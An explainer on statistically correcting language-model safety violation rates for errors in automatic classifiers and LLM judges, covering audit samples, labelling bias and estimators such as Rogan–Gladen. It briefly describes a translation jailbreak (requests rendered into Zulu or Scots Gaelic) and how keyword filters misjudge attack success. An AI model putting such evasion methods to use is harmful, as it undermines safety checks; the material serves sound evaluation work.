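# Correcting violation-rate estimates for errors in the automatic classifier

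## Why counting the classifier's flags gives the wrong rate

A violation rate is the share of a language model's responses that break a stated rule, such as a ban on helping with weapons or encouraging self-harm. Developers publish these rates when they release a model, and outside auditors estimate them to check the developers' claims. There are usually many thousands of responses, too many for people to read, so evaluators pass them to a classifier. The classifier may be a list of keywords, a small model trained for the job, or a second large language model given the rule in its instructions (an "LLM judge"). The evaluators then report the number of flagged responses divided by the total.

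The classifier misses some violations and flags some harmless responses. Unless these two kinds of mistake happen to balance, counting its flags gives a rate that is too high or too low, and scoring more responses won't reduce the error. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they measure disease with imperfect tests, and Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the classic correction in 1978. Like newer methods from machine learning, their method needs a small sample of responses that humans have labelled and the classifier has also scored.

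### What the rate is a rate of

Measuring a violation rate requires a rule for what counts as a violation, which is easy to confuse with the classifier that applies it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, separate the two for attack success rates, which are violation rates under deliberate attack. They distinguish the success criterion, which for a company policy would be an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks it, from the judge that stands in for the criterion during the experiment. The evaluator wants to know how often responses meet the criterion. Errors can arise before any judge has run. When they went through the ten prompts that an earlier benchmark had filed under "Political Activities", they found only one where a compliant answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

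False alarms also affect the scores developers publish. In the system card for GPT-5.5 (the safety report that accompanies the model), OpenAI put an asterisk on a score of 0.868 in the hate category and explained that requests to translate text containing disallowed content had caused it. Translating such text does not break OpenAI's policies, so these were false alarms.

The population of prompts matters just as much, because a model's violation rate varies from one set to another. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI ran its standard tests for disallowed content and also estimated rates on de-identified conversations that resemble real user traffic. A rate measured on prompts written to provoke the model is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use, and vice versa.

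The violation rate also depends on the unit counted. Part of the GPT-5.4 card reports the share of assistant messages that do not violate policy, so one minus that share is a violation rate per message. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper on OpenAI's site, gives rates per 100,000 conversation turns. Attack success rates usually count requests, and a request counts as a success if any one of several responses to it passes the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has roughly a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts.

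Finally, each response needs a label that counts as the truth. Researchers usually use the human label, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) do in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. Humans do mislabel things, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) adds an extension for imperfect human checking, but the basic methods all rely on that label being correct.

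Without such labels, a disagreement between classifiers is hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates a harmful request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic and then translates the answer back. A keyword filter, which counted every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, scored the attack at 144 of 150 cases, or 96.0%. A Qwen3 model with detailed scoring instructions scored it at 4 of 150, or 2.7%. When the researchers read the 50 final responses from one of the target models, they found that 31 were just the request translated back into English. This suggests that the keyword filter counted too many successes, but it does not show that 2.7% is correct. Nguyen and colleagues say that counting either evaluator's mistakes would require independent reference labels for individual responses.

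The violation rate, θ, is the share of responses in the stated population that the reference human labelling would judge to break the stated rule. The flagged rate, p, is the share of those same responses that the classifier marks as violating.

### The two-by-two table

The example that runs through everything below is invented. A developer has 100,000 responses from a new model, and its classifier flags 5,500 of them, so the flagged rate is 5.5%. These 100,000 responses are the scored set, and they carry only the classifier's verdict. The developer also draws a separate random sample of 1,000 responses from the same population, runs the classifier on them, and has people label every one. This is the audit sample. Crossing the human label with the classifier's verdict gives four counts:

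| Human label | Classifier flags | Classifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 44 | 936 | 980 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Reading along the rows gives the classifier's error rates. Sensitivity, q1, is the probability that the classifier flags a response that is a violation; here it is 16/20 = 0.80. Specificity, q0, is the probability that it passes a response that is not a violation, 936/980 = 0.955. One minus the specificity is the false-positive rate, 4.5%. Adding the two and subtracting one gives Youden's J, here 0.755, which is 0 for a classifier no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. (The sensitivity rests on only twenty violations, so it is a shaky number.)

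Precision, calculated from the first column, is the share of flagged responses that are violations, 16/60 = 0.27. Nearly three in four flags are false alarms, even though the classifier passes more than 95% of harmless responses. Harmless responses outnumber violations 49 to 1, so a small error rate on them produces more flags than a high detection rate on the violations. If violations become more common, precision rises even though the classifier has not improved. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give this dependence as a reason not to choose judges by precision.

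Overall accuracy is no better as a guide. The classifier in the example agrees with the human label on 952 of 1,000 responses, but a classifier that never flagged anything would agree on 980. Choi and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with real models. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions correctly. Because about 81% of those answers were correct, a judge that accepted every answer would have scored only a few points lower.

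### From the true rate to the flagged rate

Flags come from two places. Violations make up a share θ of all responses, and the classifier flags a fraction q1 of them. Harmless responses make up the remaining 1 − θ, and the classifier wrongly flags a fraction 1 − q0 of those. Adding the two contributions gives

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0).

The audit sample satisfies this equation by construction: 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.045 = 0.060, or 60 flags in 1,000. The classifier flagged 5.5% of the 100,000 scored responses, compared with 6.0% of the audit sample, but chance could easily produce a gap of this size in a sample of 1,000.

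Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, draws the consequence: the share of flags is an estimate of p, and p equals θ at every true rate only if the classifier is perfect. Bias is the statistician's word for the gap between what an estimate averages out to over repeated samples and the quantity it is meant to estimate. For the raw count the bias is p − θ, and rearranging the formula gives

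p − θ = (1 − θ)(1 − q0) − θ(1 − q1).

The first term is the share of all responses that are false alarms, and the second is the share that are missed violations. So the raw count is too high when false alarms outnumber misses and too low when misses outnumber false alarms. The two balance at one particular true rate,

θ* = (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1),

which is the crossover rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive it and work through a judge with q0 = 0.7 and q1 = 0.9, for which the crossover is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Below a true rate of 75% that judge counts too many, and above it too few.

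For the invented classifier the crossover is about 18%. With its error rates held fixed, the expected flagged rate and the precision change with the true rate like this:

| True violation rate θ | Expected flagged rate p | Bias (points) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.6% | +4.5 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 5.2% | +4.2 | 0.15 |
| 2% | 6.0% | +4.0 | 0.27 |
| 5% | 8.3% | +3.3 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 12.0% | +2.0 | 0.66 |
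| 18.3% | 18.3% | 0 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 27.1% | −2.9 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 42.2% | −7.8 | 0.95 |

The expected flagged rate cannot fall below the false-positive rate of 4.5%, even for a model that never breaks the rule. If a developer cut true violations from 2% to 0.1%, a twentyfold improvement, the flagged rate would fall only from 6.0% to 4.6%. Collot and colleagues describe this flattening with the slope of the line, J, which is 0.755 here, so the flagged rate changes by 0.755 times the change in the true rate. The rest of the distortion comes from the false-positive rate, 1 − q0, which is a constant in the flagged rate regardless of how the model behaves.

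Safety evaluators mostly work in the upper rows of such a table, where the raw count is too high. The deployment-simulation paper plots rates between 1 and 100 per 100,000 turns. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 and the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless turn in a thousand, it would raise about 100 false alarms per 100,000 turns, ten times the number of real violations.

Counting flags can overestimate or underestimate the rate, and the two real data sets in Collot and colleagues show both errors. In a set of 1,000 safety responses with a true rate of 8.3%, one judge caught 63 of the 83 violations and raised 133 false alarms, so it flagged 19.6% of the responses. A second judge caught only 47 and raised 69 false alarms, so it flagged 11.6%. The second data set concerned response format, and 200 of its 1,000 items belonged to the class the judges were meant to detect. One judge raised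 no false alarms but found only 40 of the 200, so its raw count would have given a rate of 4% instead of 20%.

In the safety example, the second judge's raw count is closer to the true rate than the first judge's (3.3 points off against 11.3), even though the second judge is worse by Youden's J (0.49 against 0.61). It misses 43% of the violations, and those misses happen to cancel about half of its false alarms. In a population with a different true rate, they would cancel a different share. A raw count that is close to the human figure once is therefore weak evidence that it will be close again.

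A judge's accuracy alone does not determine the size of the bias. Chouldechova and colleagues construct two systems with the same true attack success rate, 0.5, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The expected measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. These rates imply that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second. The judge makes mistakes equally often on both systems, but its mistakes on the second are mostly false alarms.

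### Why scoring more responses does not help

Any estimate from a sample also has random error. The standard error measures this as the standard deviation the estimate would have over repeated samples of the same size. For a share s of k randomly drawn responses, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/k), so quadrupling the number of responses halves it. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the sample, using a method meant to produce ranges that contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The simplest version is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Coverage is how often the method's intervals actually contain the true value, and a method for 95% intervals has failed if its coverage is far below 95%.

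In the example, the raw estimate of 5.5% has a standard error of 0.07 points, which gives an interval from 5.36% to 5.64%. The standard error depends only on the flagged rate and the number of responses, not on q1 or q0, so it describes only how well the developer knows p. Scoring a million responses instead of 100,000 would narrow the interval to between 5.46% and 5.54%, but it would not correct for the classifier's errors.

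The audit found 20 violations in 1,000, so the estimate from human labels alone is 2.0%, with a standard error of 0.44 points and an interval from about 1.1% to 2.9%. This estimate is imprecise but unbiased, because the sample is random and the labels count as the truth. Its whole interval lies well below that of the raw count, so chance in sampling cannot plausibly explain the difference.

Suppose the true rate is 2%. The raw count from 100,000 classifier verdicts is then off by 3.5 points, which is also the standard error of an estimate from only 16 human labels. Sixteen labels are close to useless for a 2% rate, since most such samples would contain no violation, and the raw count is no more accurate. But the raw count's standard error is only 0.07 points, and to match that with human labels alone, the developer would need to label about 38,000 responses. Avoiding that much labeling is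 the reason to try to correct the classifier's verdicts instead of discarding them.

Lee and colleagues measured the coverage of the raw interval by simulation. They used the judge described above, with q0 = 0.7 and q1 = 0.9, and varied the true rate from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. They count correct answers where a safety evaluator would count violations, but the algebra is the same. For each true rate, they simulated 1,000 scored responses, computed the ordinary interval around the raw count, and repeated this 10,000 times. The interval had near-zero coverage at all but a few of the 21 true rates.

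By the formula, the bias is zero at a true rate of 0.75, the crossover, so the interval should have its stated coverage there. At true rates of 0.70 and 0.80, the bias is 2 points against a standard error of about 1.4, and a normal approximation puts coverage at around 70%. At a true rate of 0.5, the raw flag rate averages 0.60, more than six standard errors too high, and the interval almost never contains the true rate.

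More data makes the coverage worse. At a true rate of 0.70, increasing the scored responses from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers coverage under the same approximation from about 70% to below 1%. The bias stays at 2 points while the interval narrows, so the interval almost always misses the true rate.

A simulation like this only shows what follows from its assumptions, but the failure also appears in real data. Fiedler studied the harder task of estimating the difference in accuracy between two models. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics and biology questions with known answers, using two LLM judges. In all four combinations of subject and judge, the 95% interval around the raw difference did not contain the true difference. Lee and colleagues, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, also found biased raw win rates for all six chatbots they checked against human preference votes. This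 evidence covers only two exam subjects and six chatbots, but it points in the direction the algebra predicts.

### What a correction can use

The developer in the example has a large scored set, which gives a very precise estimate of p, and a small audit sample, which gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate of θ. The two can be combined because the audit sample also shows how the classifier's verdicts relate to the human labels. Chen and colleagues distinguish two ways to combine the scored set and the audit sample.

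One correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses the classifier's error rates. The audit sample supplies estimates of q1 and q0, which leaves θ as the only unknown in the formula for p, so the developer can solve for it. The other, the basic form of prediction-powered inference, instead takes the flagged rate in the scored set and subtracts the classifier's average error on the audited responses. In the audit, the classifier flagged 60 of 1,000 responses and the humans found 20 violations, so the developer would subtract an overcount of 4.0 percentage points.

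## Drawing and labelling the audit sample

Both corrections treat the audit sample as a small copy of the scored set with the true labels attached. If it is a poor copy, or if the labels are wrong, the corrected rate can be badly off, and its interval will give no sign of it. To get a usable audit, the developer does the following, in this order:

1. Fix the rule and the population.
2. Draw the audit responses at random from that population.
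3. Have people label them without seeing the classifier's verdict.
4. Run the same classifier version and prompt on them as on the scored set.
5. Keep them out of any tuning of the classifier.

### The rule, the population and the draw

The developer writes the rule down before labelling starts because labellers refine a vague rule as they read. After 200 responses they may have decided that violence in fiction is acceptable, and their first 200 labels then follow a different rule from the rest. The developer can detect this by having the same people relabel the first 50 responses at the end. The developer also needs to define the population just as exactly, including which dates and languages it covers and whether empty responses count.

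A developer who skips this step may borrow existing labels, such as those from a public benchmark of harmful prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two such benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. On a word-based measure of similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the user queries. A false-positive rate measured on prompts like these is weak evidence of the rate on homework questions.

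In a random draw, every response in the population has the same chance of entering the audit. An audit of responses that users reported, or that looked interesting, will contain too many violations. Suppose that violations are five times as likely as harmless responses to enter the audit, and that the true rate is 2%. Violations then make up 9.3% of the audit, which is the estimate from the human labels alone. Subtracting the classifier's overcount in the audit from the flagged rate gives 3.8%. Solving for θ with the classifier's error rates would still work in this artificial case, because q1 and q0 do not depend on how many violations the audit contains. But users probably report the blatant violations, which the classifier also catches more easily, and that would make q1 wrong too.

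*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) simulated this problem with 46,418 housing records, making expensive homes two, five or ten times as likely to be labelled. Every method tested gave biased estimates, including the one that used only the labelled homes. Labellers who skip long or upsetting responses can cause the same bias in an audit, even if the sample was originally drawn at random.

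One check needs no extra labels, since the classifier has scored both sets. In the distorted audit it would flag about 11.5% of responses, compared with 6% in the population. The half-point gap in the running example is well within chance. Song and colleagues recommend comparing other observable features too, which here could be prompt length or topic. A match is reassuring but proves nothing about the violations themselves, because nobody has labelled the scored set. (Unequal chances are acceptable if the developer sets them in advance and weights the results accordingly.)

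### Labelling without the classifier's verdict

Labellers who can see a verdict tend to go along with it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment in which 410 annotators assigned themes to quotations from community conversations. Some worked unaided and others saw labels suggested by a language model. The second group adopted the suggestions often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. Language models also scored significantly higher when they were evaluated against the assisted labels. The suggestions did not make annotators faster, but annotators who saw them reported more confidence in their work.

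In the running example, suppose the labellers saw the classifier's verdicts and accepted half of its mistakes. They would label 22 of the 44 false alarms as violations, and 2 of the 4 missed violations as harmless. The audit would then show 40 violations instead of 20, and the estimated rate would double from 2.0% to 4.0%. The classifier would also look better than it is, with a sensitivity of 0.95 instead of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.977 instead of 0.955.

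However, an older study, *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), found that students labelling tweets corrected many wrong suggestions, and took this as a sign that they were not very susceptible to the model's errors. But counting corrections leaves out the wrong suggestions that the students accepted. Hiding the verdict takes little effort, so it is worth doing while its influence on labellers remains in doubt. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) hid both the judge's scores and the names of the models that had written the responses.

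The classifier's verdict can still be useful once annotators have made their own first judgment. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators saw the model's output only at that point, and an expert then reviewed the disagreements. The model had caught several cases that people had overlooked. But for measuring error rates, reviewing only the disagreements is one-sided. With a yes-or-no label, it can only move the human labels towards the classifier's, since nobody rechecks the responses on which both were wrong. The reviewer should therefore also recheck a random share of the agreements. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) used two LLM judges. One of the researchers blindly labelled all 252 responses on which the judges disagreed and 252 on which they agreed, then weighted the two groups by their frequency.

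### The same classifier on both sets

A classifier's error rates apply only to the version, prompt and threshold with which they were measured. The two judges in *Damage Predicts Recovery* agreed on 91.6% of responses, but switching from one to the other raised the evaluated models' scores by 4 to 15 points.

Suppose the provider updates the developer's judge after the audit but before the main run, and the judge's false-positive rate falls from 4.5% to 3%. At a true violation rate of 2%, the new version flags about 4.5% of the scored set. Subtracting the old overcount of 4.0 points leaves 0.5%, a quarter of the true rate. The human labels remain usable, so the developer can prevent this error by rerunning the judge on the audit responses at the same time as on the scored set, with the same amount of conversation in view.

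### Many responses to one prompt

The standard errors so far assume that the 1,000 audited responses are independent. They are not if the sample consists of ten responses to each of 100 prompts, because a prompt that elicits one violation will often elicit several. Turns from the same conversation are not independent either.

The survey statistician Leslie Kish described the loss of information with the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of an estimate. For groups of k responses it is approximately

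1 + (k − 1)ρ,

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. With k = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 1,000 responses then carry as much information as 1,000/3.7, or about 270 independent ones. The standard error of the 2.0% estimate grows by √3.7, from 0.44 to 0.85 points, and the 95% interval widens to between 0.3% and 3.7%.

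A correlation of 0.3 is plausible. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, reports 0.258 among answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, its 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. Adaptive attacks are a more extreme case. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last response, has run only one trial.

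Correlation between responses to the same prompt can reduce the precision of the sensitivity estimate more than that of the overall rate. If the 20 violations in the audit came from only four prompts, they might provide little more information about q1 than four independent observations. The correlation should therefore be estimated separately among violations and among harmless responses. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) similarly estimates the correlation between repeated verdicts on the same answer separately for correct and incorrect answers. If the two groups were pooled, the estimate would also reflect the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for them.

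The developer can get a valid interval by resampling whole prompts, a method called the cluster bootstrap. A computer draws 100 prompts with replacement from the original 100, keeping all ten responses each time a prompt is drawn. It recalculates the corrected rate and repeats the process a few thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. If the scored set also contains several responses per prompt, the computer must resample that set by prompt too.

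This works less well with few groups. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated 20 people who each contributed about 30 texts. A cluster bootstrap stabilised for small samples reached 91.7% coverage instead of the intended 95%. Resampling people and then texts within each person brought coverage to 94.7%. For the related method of cluster-robust standard errors, *GYROval* (2026) cites a customary minimum of about 50 groups. It is better to avoid the problem when designing the sample. For the same labelling effort, one response to each of 1,000 prompts gives the developer more information than ten responses to each of 100.

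### Labels that also tuned the classifier

Using the same audit sample to choose the judge's prompt or threshold and then to measure its errors tends to underestimate those errors, because the chosen version did well on those responses partly by chance. The temptation to reuse the sample arises because human labels are expensive.

Suppose the developer tries ten judge prompts, all with a true false-positive rate of 4.5%, and keeps the one with the fewest false positives among the 980 harmless responses. If the prompts' errors were independent, the chosen prompt's measured rate would be about 3.5% on average, but it would still wrongly flag 4.5% of harmless responses in the scored set. Using 3.5% in the earlier formula gives a θ of 3.3% instead of 2.0%. Real prompts share many of their errors, which makes the effect smaller, but an error of one percentage point in the false-positive rate is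 still large when only 2% of responses are violations.

A judge can agree with human labels less often on new items than on the items used to tune its prompt. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* tuned a judge prompt on 540 labelled items, using DeepSeek as the judge, and held out another 108. DeepSeek's chance-corrected agreement with the human labels fell from 0.555 on the tuning items to 0.350 on the held-out items. With the same prompt, Kimi K3 scored 0.712 on the tuning items and 0.711 on the held-out items. The held-out sample is small, but the contrast is consistent with a prompt that had adapted to DeepSeek's mistakes on the tuning items.

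Training a model on the audit labels is worse than using them to choose among a few prompts. Song and colleagues trained a flexible model on 2,000 homes and reused 1,000 of them for inference. Their 90% intervals for one coefficient contained the true value only 51% of the time and were about a third as wide as intervals from the labels alone. When they trained only on the other 1,000 homes, the intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time. Reuse did little harm when the training data contained 23,000 other homes, because the reused homes then had little influence on the model.

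The plain remedy is sample splitting: one part of the labels for tuning and the rest for measuring. If the developer splits the audit in half, the sensitivity rests on about ten violations instead of twenty. Cross-fitting avoids this waste by rotating the parts. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine it with the correction that subtracts the average error. In the running example, with five parts, it would go like this:

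1. Divide the 1,000 audit responses at random into five folds of 200, keeping all responses to one prompt in the same fold.
2. For each fold, tune a version of the classifier on the other 800 responses.
3. Run all five versions on the scored set and average their flagged rates.
4. Run each version on the fold it has not seen, and compare its verdicts with the human labels.
5. Subtract the average error in step 4 from the average flagged rate in step 3.

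In symbols, with K folds and m audit responses,

θ̂ = (1/K) Σⱼ pⱼ − (1/m) Σⱼ Σ_{i in fold j} (fⱼ(i) − yᵢ).

Here pⱼ is the flagged rate of version j on the scored set, fⱼ(i) is 1 if that version flags response i and 0 otherwise, and yᵢ is 1 if the human label is a violation. Suppose the five versions flag 4.6% of the scored set on average. In the audit sample, they flag 48 responses in total and humans find 20 violations. The 28 excess flags are 2.8% of the audit sample, so the estimate is 4.6 − 2.8 = 1.8%. The estimate is unbiased because each version's audit fold is as new to it as the scored set, so its flagged rates on the two match on average and cancel, leaving the average human label.

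Zrnic and Candès estimated deforestation in the Amazon from satellite images, using between 319 and 957 labels. Cross-prediction gave narrower intervals than plain splitting, and its intervals varied less from one random split to the next. In Song and colleagues' housing data, however, cross-prediction sometimes gave wider intervals than the labels alone when the model had only three weak predictors.

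Cross-fitting works well for thresholds and automatic training, which a computer can repeat from scratch for each fold. A plain split is safer for hand-written judge prompts, because a person who has read all 1,000 responses can't write a prompt for one fold without being influenced by the 200 responses held out from it.

### Errors in the human labels

A tired labeller on an ordinary afternoon can depart from the reference labelling that defines θ. Choi and colleagues describe the human labels with the same equation as the classifier's flags. If labellers recognise a share s of true violations and wrongly mark a share a of harmless responses, the share they mark as violations is

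r = θs + (1 − θ)a.

If labellers catch every violation but wrongly mark 1% of harmless responses as violations, then at a true rate of 2% they mark 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.98% of responses. This is almost 50% above the true rate, and about a third of the marked responses are harmless. At a true rate of 0.1%, the same labellers would mark about 1.1% of responses, about eleven times the true rate.

Neither correction can remove this error, because both adjust the classifier to match the labels. Suppose the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the labellers'. The classifier flags 80% of the true violations but only 4.5% of the harmless responses that labellers marked by mistake, so its apparent sensitivity drops from 0.80 to 0.552. Its apparent specificity stays at 0.955, and it flags 6.01% of responses. The error-rate correction gives (0.0601 − 0.045)/(0.552 − 0.045), which is 2.98%. The other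 correction subtracts an overcount of 6.01 − 2.98 = 3.03 points and also gives 2.98%. A larger audit would reduce the uncertainty around this estimate but would not remove the labelling error.

If the labellers' error rates are known, the equation can be solved for θ: θ = (r − a)/(s − a), or (0.0298 − 0.01)/0.99 = 2.0%. Choi and colleagues show that the same information can be used to recover the classifier's true error rates, provided the classifier and the labellers err independently on responses with the same true status. But measuring a and s requires responses whose true status experts have determined. If a is estimated from 500 responses that experts found harmless, its standard error is 0.44 percentage points, as large as that of the original 2.0% estimate, and the standard error of the corrected rate rises to about 0.70 points.

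Having a second person label the same responses is often a better use of the money. Two independent labellers with these error rates would disagree on about 19 responses in 1,000, almost as many as the 20 true violations. Taking the majority of three labels would cut the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.03% and bring the measured rate down to 2.03%. Adjudication replaces the vote with an expert, who decides the cases where the labellers disagree. Both methods depend on the labellers making different mistakes.

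### Estimating rater errors without a known truth

Statisticians have also tried to estimate the raters' error rates from their pattern of agreement alone, treating the true status as an unobserved, or latent, class. Hui and Walter (1980) showed that two imperfect tests can be enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different rates. Cross-tabulating two raters' labels gives four cells that sum to 100%, so each population supplies three independent proportions, or six in all. There are also six unknowns: the violation rate in each population, and the sensitivity and specificity of each rater. With one population there would be five unknowns and only three proportions.

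An evaluator could use ordinary traffic and deliberately provocative prompts as the two populations. This method requires each rater to have the same error rates on both populations, which is doubtful if the provocative prompts are harder to judge.

Dawid and Skene's (1979) method for several raters starts from a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote, and estimates each rater's error rates against those answers. It then recalculates the probability that each item is a violation, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilise. With three raters, the method needs only one population.

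The basic versions of both methods assume conditional independence, meaning that among responses with the same true status, one rater's mistake does not make another's more likely. Text that looks like a violation to everyone breaks this assumption. The requests to translate hateful text that produced false alarms in GPT-5.5's system card are a plausible example. If the true violation rate were 2%, and all the raters mistook the same 1% of harmless responses for violations but made no other errors, they would agree on every response. The fitted model would then estimate a violation rate of about 3% and no rater errors.

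Using several LLM judges as raters does not remove the problem, since they may make the same mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* allows for correlation among a language model's repeated verdicts on the same item. This helps avoid the overconfidence that comes from treating those verdicts as independent, but agreement data alone still can't reveal a mistake that every rater makes.

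### When the rule has more than one reading

All of these methods assume that each response has a true status, but competent raters sometimes disagree because the rule does not settle the case. This was so for most of the benchmark prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues checked against OpenAI's policy. Schroeder and colleagues found low to medium agreement among annotators on their themes. Only 13 or 14 of 15 people agreed on even the four clearest items from one of their data sets, chosen to test basic understanding.

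Anglin suggests that researchers who don't want to treat either the classifier or the labellers as the truth can report agreement instead. Positive agreement is twice the number of items both mark as violations, divided by the total number of marks from both. In the running example it is 32/80, or 0.40. It measures how much their marks overlap, but it can't replace θ, because calculating a violation rate requires deciding what counts as a violation.

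Taking a majority vote hides that decision from the reader. Suppose three raters had labelled the running example, and all three marked 14 of the 20 violations while only two marked the other 6. Another 9 responses received one vote each and were labelled harmless. The violation rate is then 1.4% if only unanimous cases count, 2.0% by majority and 2.9% if any vote counts. That spread is nearly as wide as the sampling interval of 1.1% to 2.9%, and more raters would not necessarily narrow it. The developer can ask whoever owns the rule to settle the disputed kind of case and then relabel the responses, or can publish the rate under each reading.

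## Correcting the count with the classifier's error rates

The formula p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0) gives the flagged rate that a violation rate of θ would produce. The developer has measured the flagged rate and wants the violation rate, so the developer solves the formula for θ:

θ̂ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q1 + q0 − 1).

The hat marks an estimate. The numerator is the flagged rate minus the false-positive rate, 1 − q0. This subtraction removes the flags the classifier would raise even if the model never broke the rule. The denominator is Youden's J. Dividing by J scales up the remainder, because each percentage point added to the true violation rate raises the flagged rate by only J percentage points.

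In the running example, the false-positive rate is 44/980, or 4.49%. Subtracting it from the flagged rate of 5.50% leaves 1.01 points, and dividing by 0.755 gives a corrected rate of 1.34%.

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The computer scientist George Forman introduced the same formula to machine learning in the 2000s as "adjusted count".

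The corrected rate of 1.34% is lower than the 2.0% from the audit's human labels because the classifier flagged 5.5% of the scored set but 6.0% of the audit. Since the audit's counts satisfy the formula exactly, the corrected rate equals the audit's human rate plus the difference in flagged rates divided by J: 2.0 + (5.5 − 6.0)/0.755 = 1.34. The correction attributes the whole difference to a lower violation rate in the scored set, although it may be due to chance.

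### The version with precision

Some evaluators know the classifier's precision because they review the responses it flags. They can use an equivalent formula:

θ̂ = p × precision / q1.

Flagged violations make up p × precision of all responses, and dividing by the sensitivity adds back the violations that the classifier missed. The correction only works if the evaluator measured precision in a population with the same violation rate as the scored set. In the distorted audit from the previous section, violations were five times as likely as harmless responses to enter the sample, so the classifier's precision there would be about 0.65. With a flagged rate of 6.0%, that precision would give a corrected rate of 4.8% when the true rate is 2%.

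The two formulas disagree even in the running example, where 0.055 × 0.267/0.80 gives 1.83% rather than 1.34%. The audit measured its precision of 0.27 on a sample with 2.0% violations. If the true rate in the scored set were 1.34%, the precision there would be 0.19.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

The flagged rate, the specificity and the sensitivity all carry sampling error. To see how much each matters, change one slightly and hold the other two fixed. A small error in p moves θ̂ by 1/J times as much. An error in q0 moves it by (1 − θ)/J times as much, and an error in q1 by θ/J times as much in the opposite direction. Squaring these multipliers, applying them to the variances of the inputs and adding the results gives the approximation that Lee and colleagues use:

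Var(θ̂) ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ̂)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ̂²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / J².

Here m0 and m1 are the numbers of harmless and violating responses in the audit, 980 and 20 in the example. All figures in the next table except the multipliers and shares are in percentage points.

| Input | Its standard error | Multiplier | Effect on θ̂ | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate (100,000 responses) | 0.07 | 1.32 | 0.10 | 1% |
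| Specificity (980 harmless responses) | 0.66 | 1.31 | 0.86 | 96% |
| Sensitivity (20 violations) | 8.9 | 0.018 | 0.16 | 3% |

The total standard error is 0.88 points, twice the 0.44 points from human labels alone, so adding the 100,000 classifier verdicts made the estimate less precise.

Most of the standard error comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate. The audit estimates that rate only to within about 1.3 points either way, and subtracting it leaves just 1.01 points. If the developer knew the false-positive rate exactly, the standard error would fall to 0.19 points. Knowing the sensitivity exactly would only reduce it to 0.87 points. The sensitivity is much less certain than the false-positive rate, but this hardly matters when the violation rate is near 1%, because sensitivity only affects how many missed violations the correction adds back. Scoring a million responses instead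 of 100,000 would leave the standard error at 0.88 points.

A larger audit doesn't change the ranking either, since it improves the human-only estimate at the same pace. Lee and colleagues derive when correction beats human labels alone, for a judge whose sensitivity and specificity both equal q and an unlimited scored set. With a large audit, the condition is

θ(1 − θ) ≥ q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)².

At a true rate of 50%, q must be at least 85%, and at 2% it must be at least 98%. With the running classifier's sensitivity of 0.80, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 4.5% to about 0.9% for the correction to be worthwhile at a true rate of 2%. At the classifier's actual error rates, the correction is worthwhile only for true rates of roughly 12% and above.

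Dividing by J² increases the variance much more for weak classifiers. It multiplies the variance by 1.75 when J is 0.755, but by 25 when J is 0.2. LLM judges can be this weak. Fiedler measured J for two of them on two models' exam answers and found values between 0.40 and 0.67 in mathematics. In biology, one judge scored 0.094 on one model's answers, with an interval from −0.056 to 0.247. Because that interval includes zero, the data do not show that the judge does better than chance, and dividing by a J this small turns sampling noise into large estimates. Fiedler recommends reporting J with its interval before trusting any corrected rate.

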